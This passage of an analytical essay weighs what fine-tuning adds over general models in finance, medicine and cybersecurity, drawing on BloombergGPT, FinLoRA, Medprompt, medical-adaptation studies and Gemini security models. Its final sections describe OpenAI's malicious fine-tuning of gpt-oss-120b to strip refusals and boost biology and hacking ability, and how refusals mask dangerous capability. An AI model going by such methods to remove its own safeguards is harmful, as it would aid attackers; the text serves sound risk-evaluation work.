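Post-training could explain a good part of the result. The PhraseBank task is to classify a sentence of financial news as good, bad or neutral for investors, and Li and colleagues rate it as easy and as needing little financial knowledge. BloombergGPT scored 51, the three open general models scored between 45 and 50, and ChatGPT scored 78 without any solved examples in the prompt. ChatGPT probably did better because it followed the prompt better, not because it had so much more financial knowledge, since 51% of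 BloombergGPT's training text was financial. Post-training is largely fine-tuning, so some of GPT-4's lead over BloombergGPT may be a benefit of fine-tuning.

One way to measure what specialised training adds would have been to train BloombergGPT a second time with general text in place of the financial half, keeping the size, the number of tokens and everything else the same. The difference between the two models would have been the closest equivalent to H1 for a model trained from scratch. But the original run took about 650,000 chip-hours, half of the team's total budget of 1.3 million, and a second would have needed about as many. Comparing two much smaller models would have taken less compute but given a rougher estimate.

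The other experiment is to fine-tune GPT-4 on financial examples and test it before and after, which would give H2. That would have been more useful to anyone deciding whether to fine-tune the best model available.

### Fine-tuning results in finance since then

Wang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *FinLoRA*, tested two newer models on 19 datasets before and after fine-tuning them on financial tasks. The models were Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small closed model that they fine-tuned through Google's service. Meta and Google had already post-trained these models for general use, so "base" here means the released version.

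Llama was fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. Training took about 15 hours on four chips and cost an estimated $15.50, compared with an estimated $2.7 million for BloombergGPT.

The next table gives accuracy before and after fine-tuning on four of the datasets that BloombergGPT popularized, on one professional exam, and on average. The last column shows accuracy for OpenAI's GPT-4o, a later model than GPT-4, without fine-tuning.

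| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | GPT-4o, not fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhraseBank | 68.7 to 85.6 | 81.0 to 87.6 | 81.1 |
| FiQA | 46.6 to 81.3 | 68.1 to 88.1 | 72.3 |
| Headlines | 45.3 to 84.7 | 76.6 to 97.3 | 80.5 |
| Entity recognition (simplified) | 48.9 to 98.1 | 65.1 to 97.3 | 52.1 |
| CFA Level I exam | 13.3 to 86.7 | 55.6 to 52.2 | 63.3 |
| Average of all 19 | 37.1 to 74.7 | 59.0 to 71.1 | 66.4 |

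The paper gives GPT-4o's average as 63.39, but the model's 19 scores average 66.4. The error seems to come from counting one score as 0.584 instead of 58.4.

The fine-tuned Llama beat the untuned GPT-4o by about 8 points on average, and the fine-tuned Gemini beat it by about 5. Fine-tuning added 37.7 points to Llama's score and 12.1 to Gemini's. Both models improved on all four datasets from the BloombergGPT comparison, with gains of 7 to 49 points.

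Companies report their accounts to the American regulator in a format called XBRL, which uses standard labels. In one of the paper's examples, the models had to label a $2.0 billion holding of shares "accounted for under the equity method". The original Llama chose the label for a majority stake, apparently because it matched on the word "equity". The fine-tuned version correctly chose the label for equity-method investments.

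The Llama gains are probably inflated, though. The CFA Level I exam for investment analysts has three options per question, so guessing should get about 33%. The original Llama got 13%. It got 45% on yes-or-no questions about headlines. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as right only if it matched the expected text exactly, so the model may often have known the answer but put it in the wrong form. Their scores for general ability probably don't measure what the model knows either. The original Llama got 1.1% on a set of school arithmetic problems and 22.9% on a general-knowledge test with four options per question, and all the fine-tuned versions they checked also got exactly 22.9% on the general-knowledge test. If fine-tuning mainly taught Llama to answer in the expected form, a better prompt might have achieved much of the same gain.

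The exam result is also strange because the training set for all four professional exams together had only 472 questions. It is hard to see how an 8-billion-parameter model could learn enough from them to beat GPT-4o by 23 points, while Gemini's scores fell on all three levels of the CFA exam. If some training questions closely resembled test questions, that might explain part of the result, but then Gemini should have benefited too. Without the four exams, Llama's average gain is still 31 points.

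Gemini's results are easier to believe because most of its starting scores look sensible. The main exception is a set of tweets about financial news, where it went from 26% to 89%. Without that dataset, its average gain is about 9 points. The gains also varied widely between tasks. Fine-tuning raised Gemini's score on financial mathematics from 19% to 66%. On a task of putting figures from company accounts into formulas, it gained only about one point, even though it started at only 54%.

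Bridgewater's document-sorting result supports the same conclusion. Together, the two studies make it very likely that fine-tuning still improves performance by a useful amount on many financial tasks. They are much less reliable on the size of the improvement, because neither shows how the base model would have done with the best available prompt.

Combining scores from different papers is risky. On FiQA, Li and colleagues measured an F1 of 87 for GPT-4 without solved examples, while Wang and colleagues measured 77 for GPT-4o, the newer model. The two teams used different test splits and prompts, which may be enough to produce this 10-point gap, larger than many of the differences people argue about. OpenAI's models probably didn't get that much worse at judging financial sentiment.

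### What Bloomberg did next

In 2023, Bloomberg's chief technology officer, Shawn Edwards, predicted that BloombergGPT would let the company tackle many new kinds of applications and would perform much better out of the box than custom models built for each one (Finextra, *Welcome to BloombergGPT, a large-scale language model built for finance*).

Three years later, Wayne Barlow, who runs Bloomberg's Terminal products, said in A-Team Insight's *Inside Bloomberg’s ASKB Roadmap* that BloombergGPT "was a research model" and that none of the company's products use it. ASKB, the conversational assistant in Bloomberg's Terminal, uses a mixture of commercial models, open-weight models and Bloomberg's own smaller custom models. Barlow said the choice depends partly on speed and partly on which model does best at a given task.

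This is good evidence that owning one large financial model, trained from scratch, did not suit Bloomberg's products. It is weaker evidence against specialisation in general, because the company still builds small models for particular jobs. Barlow did not say how those models compare with general ones, or whether Bloomberg makes them by fine-tuning.

Bloomberg still depends heavily on its own data without training a model on it. Edwards explains in Observer's *Bloomberg CTO Shawn Edwards Is Rebuilding the Terminal Into an A.I* (2026) that his team never wants the assistant, ASKB, to answer from what a model learned in training. ASKB instead looks up the relevant documents and figures, builds its answer from them and points the user to the source. This has an advantage over training for questions about this quarter's earnings, because a model's weights contain nothing that happened after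 its training data ended.

### The lesson people drew

Mollick's post is probably the best-known statement of the general lesson. He called the case part of a pattern in which "the smartest generalist frontier models beat specialized models in specialized topics". That is a fairly accurate description of GPT-4 and BloombergGPT, but his claim that GPT-4 won on "almost all finance tasks" needs a qualification, because it rests on four wins in five public tests. Li and colleagues had no GPT-4 scores for Bloomberg's twelve internal tests, which Bloomberg considered closer to its real work. The broader claim about specialised models conflicts with the same study's results for headlines, entity recognition and relation extraction.

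BloombergGPT is also a weak test of Mollick's point about the value of proprietary data. One reader replied under his post that Bloomberg's own data made up only 0.7% of the training set. That figure covers only text that Bloomberg wrote. The training set also included news that Bloomberg had bought and other private documents, so the proprietary share was somewhat higher, but web pages made up most of the financial half. A firm with a large store of truly private records can't learn much from this case about the effect of training on them.

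The post reached people who were deciding whether to fine-tune. Klinger (2024), in *BloombergGPT, Fine Tuning & Moat building*, mentioned it while discussing AI for international development. He quotes another version of Mollick's summary, in which Bloomberg "trained a GPT-3.5 class AI" on its financial data and then lost to GPT-4. Klinger acknowledges that organisations in his field can have sensible reasons to fine-tune, such as a local language that is rare in general models' training data, or rules about where data may go. BloombergGPT has little bearing on those reasons, because Bloomberg did not make it by fine-tuning.

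The phrase "GPT-3.5 class" is also too generous. BloombergGPT scored below the original 2020 GPT-3 on general knowledge (39.2 to 43.9) and reading comprehension (61.2 to 67.0), and Bloomberg trained it with a little over half as much compute as GPT-3. Because BloombergGPT started from a lower level of general ability, its heavy losses are weaker evidence that financial training was worth little than they would be if that training had been added to a model as capable as GPT-3.5. On FiQA, it still came within about 3 points of ChatGPT, while the three open general models were more than 20 points behind BloombergGPT, so the financial text may well have helped a good deal on that task.

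Developers of general models are also still pursuing specialised training. In September 2026, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for financial firms that runs on its newest model, GPT-6 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for financial services industry*, the company plans to train its models further on work that experienced analysts usually do. OpenAI evidently expects even its strongest general model to benefit from this training, though the plan doesn't prove that it will.

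## Medicine and cybersecurity: fields where both comparisons were made

Researchers in medicine and cybersecurity have compared specialist models with rival general models and with the base models they were fine-tuned from. The medical studies include the best evidence that fine-tuning can add very little. In cybersecurity, Google improved a general model by fine-tuning it, but a newer general model from Google apparently overtook the fine-tuned version within weeks.

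### GPT-4 and Med-PaLM 2

Google fine-tuned its medical specialist, Med-PaLM 2, partly on questions from the benchmarks that it also used to test the result. Nori and colleagues at Microsoft beat it by prompting GPT-4 with a method they called Medprompt. It has three steps:

1. GPT-4 answers the questions in a benchmark's training set and writes out its reasoning. The researchers throw away the reasoning wherever the answer is wrong.
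2. For each test question, a program finds the five most similar training questions and puts them in the prompt, together with their answers and GPT-4's reasoning.
3. GPT-4 answers the test question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and its most frequent answer counts.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on nine tests. MedQA has 1,273 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, PubMedQA has questions about research abstracts, and MedMCQA has questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The other six are subjects from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark.

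| Test | Med-PaLM 2 | GPT-4, simple prompt | GPT-4, Medprompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 86.5 | 81.4 | 90.2 |
| PubMedQA | 81.8 | 75.2 | 82.0 |
| MedMCQA | 72.3 | 72.4 | 79.1 |
| Clinical knowledge | 88.7 | 86.4 | 95.8 |
| Medical genetics | 92.0 | 92.0 | 98.0 |
| Anatomy | 84.4 | 80.0 | 89.6 |
| Professional medicine | 95.2 | 93.8 | 95.2 |
| College biology | 95.8 | 95.1 | 97.9 |
| College medicine | 83.2 | 76.9 | 89.0 |

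With the simple prompt, which had five solved examples, GPT-4 scored lower than Med-PaLM 2 on seven tests, tied on one and scored a tenth of a point higher on MedMCQA. With Medprompt, it scored higher on eight and tied on the ninth. Its lead on PubMedQA was one question out of 500, but its 3.7-point lead on MedQA was nearly three standard errors and probably isn't due to chance.

Evaluators call the work of bringing out a model's best performance "elicitation." With a simple prompt, GPT-4 scored lower than the specialist on MedQA. Better elicitation raised its score by 8.8 points and put it ahead.

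Google also tried several prompting strategies with Med-PaLM 2 and kept the best one for each test. The most elaborate strategy needed 44 model calls per question. But Nori and colleagues took Med-PaLM 2's scores from Google's publications, so they did not find out how it would have scored with Medprompt.

GPT-4 also had help from medical data, because Medprompt draws its examples from each benchmark's own training questions, much the same kind of material that Google used for fine-tuning. The method isn't specific to medicine, though. Compared with a prompt with no examples, it raised GPT-4's average by 7.1 points on the medical tests and by 7.3 points on tests in other subjects such as law, accounting and electrical engineering. So the result shows that GPT-4 could make good use of medical examples in its prompt, but not whether training on them would have helped it even more.

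This comparison lacks a score for PaLM 2, the base of Med-PaLM 2. Nori and colleagues do list an older Google model, Flan-PaLM, which scored 67.6 on MedQA, compared with 86.5 for Med-PaLM 2. But fine-tuning can't be credited with the full 18.9-point difference, because Flan-PaLM is based on the original PaLM and the difference includes whatever Google gained by moving to PaLM 2.

### Medical models against their own bases

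The contest between general and medical models continued after 2023. Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2025), in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, list both GPT-4 and Google's later specialist Med-Gemini among the closed models with the best results on medical benchmarks. Among open models, however, they found that Meta's general model Llama 3 8B ranked above a medical model almost nine times its size on a public leaderboard. Another team had made that 70-billion-parameter model from the older Llama 2.

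To find out what medical training adds, they didn't rely on the leaderboard but tested ten medical language models and two medical models that also read images, each against the exact model its developers had started from. The language models had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, and their bases came from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families. Most of the developers had continued pretraining on medical text, chiefly research articles from the public database PubMed. Some had added exam questions, flashcards or conversations. The makers of OpenBioLLM, which accounts for two of the ten, did not disclose what they used.

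The developers' own tests had mostly been too weak to show whether this training worked. Of the nine projects behind the twelve models, three had not compared their models with the base models. Only two had made some allowance for the choice of prompt, and none had checked whether the improvement could be due to chance. Using the same prompt for both models can favour the medical one, because a prompt that suits a new model seldom suits the model it replaces.

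Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, had worked around this in a smaller study of seven language models. They combined eleven prompt layouts, ten generated at random and one they wrote themselves, with ten different sets of three solved examples. They tested each model with all 110 combinations on separate validation questions and used the one that scored best for that model. When a medical model's developers had recommended a layout, the researchers kept it and searched only for the best examples. Those medical models were therefore tested with fewer combinations than their base models, though a recommended layout is presumably a good one.

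To account for chance, the researchers used the bootstrap. From a test of, say, 1,000 questions, a program draws 1,000 at random, allowing repeats, and calculates the difference between the two models' scores on that sample. It does this 10,000 times. If the middle 95% of the differences all fall on the same side of zero, they count a win for the model that is ahead. Otherwise they count a tie.

The next table shows how often each model in a pair won when the prompt contained three solved examples. The knowledge questions resemble those on medical exams. The clinical-note tasks use real patient records and include deciding whether a patient has diabetes and working out what a doctor's abbreviation stands for.

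| Tasks | Medical model won | Tie | Base model won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions, seven models (2024) | 12.1% | 49.8% | 38.2% |
| Clinical notes, ten models (2025) | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |

If medical training made no difference, each side would win about 2.5% of the comparisons by chance. The base models won far more often than that, so the training made the models worse on many of these tasks. The medical models also won more often than chance would explain, so the training did help in some cases. A firm choosing one of the medical models for clinical notes would have done worse than with the free general model more than half the time, and better about a quarter of the time.

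In the 2024 study, Jeong and colleagues also ran the tests with the models allowed to answer only with the letter of an option, so that no model could lose points for bad wording. The results were similar, so answer format does not explain them, although it may explain some of the financial results in *FinLoRA*.

Jeong and colleagues suggest that medical training did so little because the general models already had strong medical knowledge. They point out that the models' developers may have trained them on the same PubMed articles, in which case training on them again would add little. Clinical notes are also full of jargon, abbreviations and grammatical errors, quite unlike published research, so training on PubMed articles may prepare a model poorly for them. Further training on one kind of text can also damage abilities that the model already had.

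### What the 1.6% measures

In another experiment in the 2025 study, the researchers fine-tuned both models of each pair on the task's own training questions, after searching for the best training settings for each. The medical models then had a small advantage on knowledge questions, 1.6% in accuracy on average. They had no significant advantage on clinical notes, and the medical image models showed little or none on questions about images.

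The 1.6% is the benefit that remains from the earlier medical training after both models in each pair have been fine-tuned on the task. It doesn't show how much the task fine-tuning itself adds, or put a limit on it. Suppose task fine-tuning takes a base model from 60% to 75% and its medical version from 61% to 76.6%. The medical version finishes 1.6 points ahead, but task fine-tuning has added about 15 points to each.

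So the study is strong evidence about continued pretraining on mostly public medical text, which added little or nothing to general models that had probably read much of that text already. It is weaker evidence about training on text the base model has never seen, such as a hospital's private records, or about reinforcement learning on clinical tasks. The study also tested only small and medium-sized models from 2023 and 2024, and only on questions with a fixed set of answers.

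The four scores for medicine look like this:

| Comparison | Old base (b1) | Old specialist (s1) | New base (b2) | New specialist (s2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, closed models | PaLM 2: missing | Med-PaLM 2: 86.5 | GPT-4: 81.4 or 90.2, depending on the prompt | Fine-tuned GPT-4: missing |
| Open models, 2025 study | Llama 2: tested | Meditron and others: tested | Llama 3: tested | OpenBioLLM and others: tested |

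In the MedQA row, "old" and "new" are loose labels for models by different companies from about the same time. The open models fill every cell, which is rare, but a difference in headroom between Llama 2 and Llama 3 would still be hard to interpret because different teams trained most of the medical versions on different data. The closest to a like-for-like pair is the two versions of Med42, one built on Llama 2 70B and a later one on Llama 3 70B. Their training mixes of medical questions, flashcards and instructions were broadly similar but not identical, and only the Llama 3 base had already had post-training.

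### Google's fine-tuned security model

Google's Flash models are smaller and cheaper than its flagship models. In July 2026, Google fine-tuned one of them, the general model Gemini 3.5 Flash, into Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a specialist that finds, confirms and patches security flaws in software. *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026) reports several tests comparing the specialist with its base model.

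Google's Big Sleep team, which uses AI to look for vulnerabilities, built one of the tests from serious, hard-to-find flaws in large programs such as the Chrome and Safari browsers. 3.5 Flash Cyber did significantly better on this test than its base model, 3.5 Flash, and also beat 3.6 Flash, a newer general model. It beat 3.5 Flash again on a test that used Google's system for checking new changes to Chrome's code. The flaws in that test were not public, so the models could not have learned the answers from the internet.

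Popa and Flynn report that in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, 3.5 Flash Cyber found 55 different confirmed issues and its base model, 3.5 Flash, found 47 over the same number of runs. Anthropic's general model Claude Opus 4.6 found 36. The specialist found ten issues that neither of the other models found. The base must also have found at least two that the specialist missed, because its total was only eight lower. Fine-tuning therefore changed which flaws the model found as well as how many, but an eight-issue lead on one program is modest evidence by itself.

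Counting distinct issues is useful because finding the same flaw twice doesn't raise the total. Fine-tuning made the small language model in Strozzi's experiment quicker but not broader, whereas 3.5 Flash Cyber found more distinct flaws than its base model, at least within the number of runs Google allowed.

On the Big Sleep test, the specialist built on the older 3.5 Flash beat the newer general model, 3.6 Flash, the reverse of what happened with BloombergGPT. Security fine-tuning therefore improved on 3.5 Flash's performance on this test by more than Google's next general release did. The comparison isn't demanding, though, because 3.6 Flash was only a small step forward and came out on the same day as the specialist.

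Google had more success with fine-tuning than most of the medical teams, and its training method may explain part of the difference. According to Popa and Flynn, Google used its database of more than 700,000 open-source vulnerabilities and over ten years of results from OSS-Fuzz, its automatic bug-finding service, to select high-quality examples. The models learned to use security professionals' tools and to work through long tasks in large bodies of code. This is much closer to practising the job than training on medical articles. Much of the material concerns open-source software, so the advantage probably didn't come only from secret data. But Google does not give the details of its training method, and the fields differ in too many other ways for a firm conclusion.

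All of these results come from the company that makes the models. Popa and Flynn do not give the number of tasks in the Big Sleep and Chrome tests or any margin of error. They also report that 3.5 Flash Cyber found flaws in Google's public services within two hours and wrote a reliable attack that got past standard defences. This shows that the specialist has a dangerous capability, but not that fine-tuning supplied it, because they do not say whether 3.5 Flash could have done the same.

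### A newer generalist and a newer specialist

In September, Google released the general model Gemini 3.8 Flash together with a new specialist, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* describes an internal test in which a model must find many kinds of vulnerability in software written in 20 programming languages. The text gives the new specialist's success rate only as "exceeding 70%".

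More exact figures come from Zeeb (2026), in *Gemini 3.8 Flash & 3.8 Flash Cyber Benchmarks Explained*, a guide on the website of the AI company Vellum. Zeeb attributes these scores to a chart in Google's announcement:

- 3.5 Flash Cyber, the older specialist, 46.6%
- 3.7 Flash, a general model, 58.9%
- 3.8 Flash Cyber, the newer specialist, 71.0%

Google's own wording fits the score for 3.8 Flash Cyber. The other two rest on Zeeb's account, so they need some caution.

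If the figures are right, 3.7 Flash beat 3.5 Flash Cyber by 12.3 points. Google released 3.7 Flash on 13 August, only 23 days after announcing the specialist. This does not change the specialist's gains over its own base, 3.5 Flash, on three of Google's tests in July. Its gain on the 20-language test is unknown because there is no score for 3.5 Flash.

It is also unclear what changed in the move to 3.7 Flash. Google publishes a model card, a short technical description, for each model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) states that 3.6 Flash "is based on" 3.5 Flash. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) gives 3.6 Flash as the basis of 3.7 Flash, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) gives 3.7 Flash as the basis of 3.8 Flash. "Based on" could mean that Google kept the design and trained new weights. It could also mean that Google continued training the old weights,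 which seems the more natural reading because the releases were a few weeks apart. If so, 3.7 Flash is 3.5 Flash with further training.

On that reading, 3.7 Flash and 3.5 Flash Cyber would both be fine-tuned versions of 3.5 Flash, in the broad sense of fine-tuning, and the one with the wider and later training would have won. Further training would have produced the generalist's entire lead, though an outsider who saw a generalist overtake a specialist might conclude that further training no longer adds much.

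### The missing score for 3.8 Flash

The next table gives the scores for Google's security models. It includes CyberGym, a public benchmark for finding vulnerabilities, and CWE-Bench, which the company Collinear runs to test how well models fix them. The CyberGym scores come from Zeeb.

| Test | 3.5 Flash (b1) | 3.5 Flash Cyber (s1) | 3.7 Flash | 3.8 Flash (b2) | 3.8 Flash Cyber (s2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
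| V8 issues found | 47 | 55 | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| 20 languages | Missing | 46.6% | 58.9% | Missing | 71.0% |
| CyberGym | Missing | 77.5% | Missing | Missing | 86.2% |
| CWE-Bench | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | 47.2% |

The column for 3.8 Flash is empty, so none of these tests gives the headroom of the newest base model. On the 20-language test, it is tempting to use 3.7 Flash instead and credit specialisation with 71.0 − 58.9 = 12.1 points. But the new specialist shares its foundations with 3.8 Flash, and the 12.1 points have two parts:

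12.1 = (3.8 Flash − 3.7 Flash) + (3.8 Flash Cyber − 3.8 Flash)

The first bracket is the gain from one general model to the next, and the second is the gain from specialisation. Other tests suggest that the first could be large. On DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, Zeeb reports 65.3% for 3.7 Flash and 73.7% for 3.8 Flash, a rise of 8.4 points. If 3.8 Flash improved by the same amount at finding vulnerabilities, it would score 67.3%, and specialisation would account for only 3.7 of the 12.1 points. On a test of expert reasoning, the general model improved by only 1.3 points, and the same rise here would leave 10.8 points for specialisation. The published figures give no reason to prefer either estimate, although finding flaws in code is closer to programming than to answering expert questions.

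Safeguards make the gap even harder to interpret. Developers train general models to refuse some requests that would help an attacker, and a request to find a vulnerability can look like one. Google therefore gave 3.8 Flash Cyber looser cybersecurity safeguards than 3.8 Flash and restricted it to approved defenders. If 3.7 Flash had its usual safeguards on during the test, each refusal would have counted as a failure. If it refused a tenth of the tasks but would have solved those at the same rate as the rest, its score without refusals would be 65.4%, and more than half of the new specialist's lead would disappear.

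Refusals affect tests of this kind. In July, Popa and Flynn excluded Anthropic models released after Opus 4.6 from the Chrome comparison because those models refused the tasks. They state that Google ran its tests other than CyberGym "without safety guardrails". If it did so for both models, refusals are less likely to have distorted the July comparison with 3.5 Flash. The September announcement has no such statement about the 20-language test. For OpenAI's models, Zeeb gives CyberGym scores of 85.6% for the security model GPT-5.5 Cyber and 83.6% for the newer general model GPT-5.6 Sol. Looser safeguards could explain that two-point lead as easily as extra training could.

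Google also trained the general model in security. In its announcement, it partly credits "rigorous training in the highly demanding domain of cybersecurity" for the coding and reasoning gains that both 3.8 models share. So even a test of 3.8 Flash against 3.8 Flash Cyber, with all safeguards off, would compare a model with a lot of security training to one with more, or perhaps to nearly the same model under looser rules. A small difference would mean that the last stage of specialisation added little, but security training as a whole could still have added a lot, because most of its effect would already be in the base model's score.

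This makes the general model more important to anyone worried about misuse. The security training that would once have produced a separate specialist, available only to approved defenders, is now partly in 3.8 Flash, which Google sells to everybody. Its safeguards therefore have to prevent more potential misuse.

### Gemini 4 and the test of fixing flaws

By the end of October, the newer specialist, Google's 3.8 Flash Cyber, had probably fallen behind as well. At its release, Google reported that it scored 47.2% on CWE-Bench, just below a leading frontier model at 47.8%, and stressed that its model cost much less to run. A later results table from Google DeepMind lists 68.0% for both Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new flagship general model, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and 67.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

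Argon leads by 20.8 points, but the two scores may come from different versions of the test or different set-ups. Another Google DeepMind table uses CWE-Bench v2, so Collinear has revised the benchmark at least once. Argon is also a flagship, while 3.8 Flash Cyber belongs to a family of small, fast models, so part of the lead would come from size. A customer who has to scan a large codebase every day might still prefer the cheaper specialist.

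Google's next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, is hard to classify as a general model or a specialist. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors*, describes it as a frontier model designed for software engineering and cybersecurity, but Google also tests it on office work, science and computer use, and plans to offer it to consumers. Carbon scored 71.0% on CWE-Bench, three points more than Argon. (3.8 Flash Cyber's 71.0% on the 20-language test is an unrelated result.) On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can work out if a vulnerability is exploitable, Carbon scored 54.8% and Argon 42.0%.

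It is unclear how much of the 12.8-point rise on ExploitGym came from a stronger focus on security, because Carbon improved at most things and Google has not published scores for a version of it without the security training. Google DeepMind's table also has Carbon ahead of Argon by nine points on a broad index of general ability and by eight on a test of computer use. According to Pogorelec, Google ran Carbon's security evaluations without guardrails, so refusals should not have lowered its scores. Customers will use the model with safeguards, and Google is at first limiting access to a group of cyber defenders while it refines those safeguards.

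## Measuring what fine-tuning adds to a model about to be released

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with about 117 billion parameters. Before the release, the company fine-tuned copies of it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and compared them with the original. Google did not publish a comparison of this kind for 3.8 Flash.

Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often a model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, object that this tests only the released version, and that a determined attacker can train the model to stop refusing or to do harmful work better. They call their method malicious fine-tuning.

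According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI had already post-trained this base model with reinforcement learning on coding, mathematics, science and the use of tools such as a web browser.

### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, a good reinforcement learning system, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. The OpenAI researchers acted as the attacker themselves, using the company's training system for its own reasoning models, so they were probably more capable than most real attackers would be.

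Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers should write down such assumptions before they test, and lists six things to specify, including money, expertise and time. OpenAI's description covers money and expertise but sets no time limit. This omission is important because people can keep the model on their own computers for years.

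The researchers trained one version only to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and its scores on general science questions did not fall. Two other versions also received training in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI did not release any of them.

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, also covers a model's ability to speed up AI research. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the model specifically for this ability, because it was far from the threshold and they thought a little more training was unlikely to change that. They therefore assumed that the headroom for AI research was small and did not measure it.

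### What changed in biology

A model reaches the framework's "High" threshold in biology when it could give a novice real help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI tested for this with four sets of proxy questions. The table compares the fine-tuned model with human experts on each set.

| Test | What the model has to do | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above |
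| Tacit Knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on know-how that rarely gets written down | 80% for the experts' most common answers | Below |
| ProtocolQA | Find what went wrong in a published laboratory procedure | 54% | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench | Do the same for unpublished procedures | 36.4% | Below |

Fine-tuning raised scores substantially on many of the biology tests. Scores rose most on Gryphon Free Response. The released model refuses these questions and so scores zero, but after fine-tuning it scored higher than the experts.

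The fine-tuned model did less well on the two tests of debugging procedures, even though the researchers had added training data aimed at that weakness. On ProtocolQA, OpenAI reports that every model it tested also scored below the median expert's 42%, so the fine-tuned model was at least 12 points short of the 54% mark. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the model had not reached High in biology or cybersecurity.

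Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to web browsing and to the model no longer refusing requests, and some of it to added skill in biology. A single before-and-after score combines these different kinds of gain.

### Willingness, tools and skill

A model may score higher after fine-tuning because it is more willing to answer, uses tools better, or can do something it could not do before.

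Refusals can hide almost any level of ability. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 0% on a set of hacking challenges because it refused all 117 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4% and refused 90.6%, so it solved every challenge it attempted. Training either model to comply could greatly raise its score without teaching it anything about hacking.

A model's willingness to comply can be measured separately from its knowledge. In *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) gave Meta's Llama 3 models multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and counted how often the models complied with dangerous requests. They multiply accuracy by the compliance rate to get what they call effective dangerous capability. Removing the safeguards greatly raised compliance, while the larger models kept or improved their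 accuracy.

Write A for accuracy and C for the share of requests the model complies with, with 1 for before and 2 for after. The change in the product then splits into two parts:

A2C2 − A1C1 = A1(C2 − C1) + C2(A2 − A1)

Suppose accuracy goes from 60% to 65% and compliance from 10% to 95%. Their product goes from 6% to about 62%, a gain of 56 points. If the compliance gain is counted first, it accounts for 51 of those points and accuracy for about 5. Counting accuracy first, while the model still refuses most requests, reduces its share to half a point, so most of the gain comes from compliance in either order.

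The formula has no term for tools. A more direct approach is to test the versions in between, as in this invented example.

| Version | Score | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Released model | 5 | |
| Trained to stop refusing | 40 | 35, from willingness |
| Also given a browser and trained to use it | 52 | 12, from tools |
| Also trained on biology | 58 | 6, from skill |

The total gap is 53 points, from 5 with safeguards to 58 with further training and tools. An inability argument has to hold without safeguards, so it should start from the score of 40 that the model gets without them. Further training and tools can add 18 points to that. A developer who reported only the 5 and the 58 would greatly overstate the effect of fine-tuning, and one who reported only the 5 would greatly understate the model's capability.

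Gains from tools are hard to separate from gains in skill. If testers give a browser only to the fine-tuned version, some of the gain comes from the browser rather than the training. If they give it to both versions, the remaining gain comes from the model getting better at searching, which one could reasonably call a skill.

Some studies come closer to measuring skill alone. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) measured the effect of fine-tuning on open models whose refusals had already been removed, so fewer refusals could not explain the gains. It also treats answer length as a possible confounder, since a grader may give a longer answer more credit even if the model's skill has not improved.

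### What changed in cybersecurity, and what didn't

OpenAI's cybersecurity tests were mostly capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver has to get past a program's defences to find hidden text. The researchers trained the model on 264 challenges that were high-school level, college level or unrated, and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. A challenge counted as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded.

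The score on professional challenges rose slightly but stayed within the confidence interval of the original model's score, so the result could reflect a small gain or none. The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning and ways of having the model choose among several possible next steps, but none of these added more than four points.

The harder tests were five simulated computer networks, known as cyber ranges, where an attacker has to string several steps together. Without hints, the success rate was zero before fine-tuning and zero afterwards. (With hints, the paper reports some successes and the model card reports none. The paper used a near-final version of the model and the card the released one, which may be why.)

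Wallace and colleagues offer an explanation for the small gains. The original model never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so training couldn't help by reducing refusals. Browsing hardly helped either. Even after training, the model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. Training could still have improved the model's skill, but most of the failures they saw had little to do with security. The model wasted time on slow commands, made mistakes with its tools, ignored hints and gave up on promising approaches. OpenAI had already trained it extensively on general work of that kind, so the researchers were not surprised that security training added little.

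This is plausible, but the study doesn't test it. Testing it would require giving the same security training to a version of gpt-oss-120b from before its broad reinforcement learning and seeing whether that version gained more. The small number of training challenges could also explain the result. If the main failures are general, an attacker might do better by training the model on general computer work than on security puzzles.

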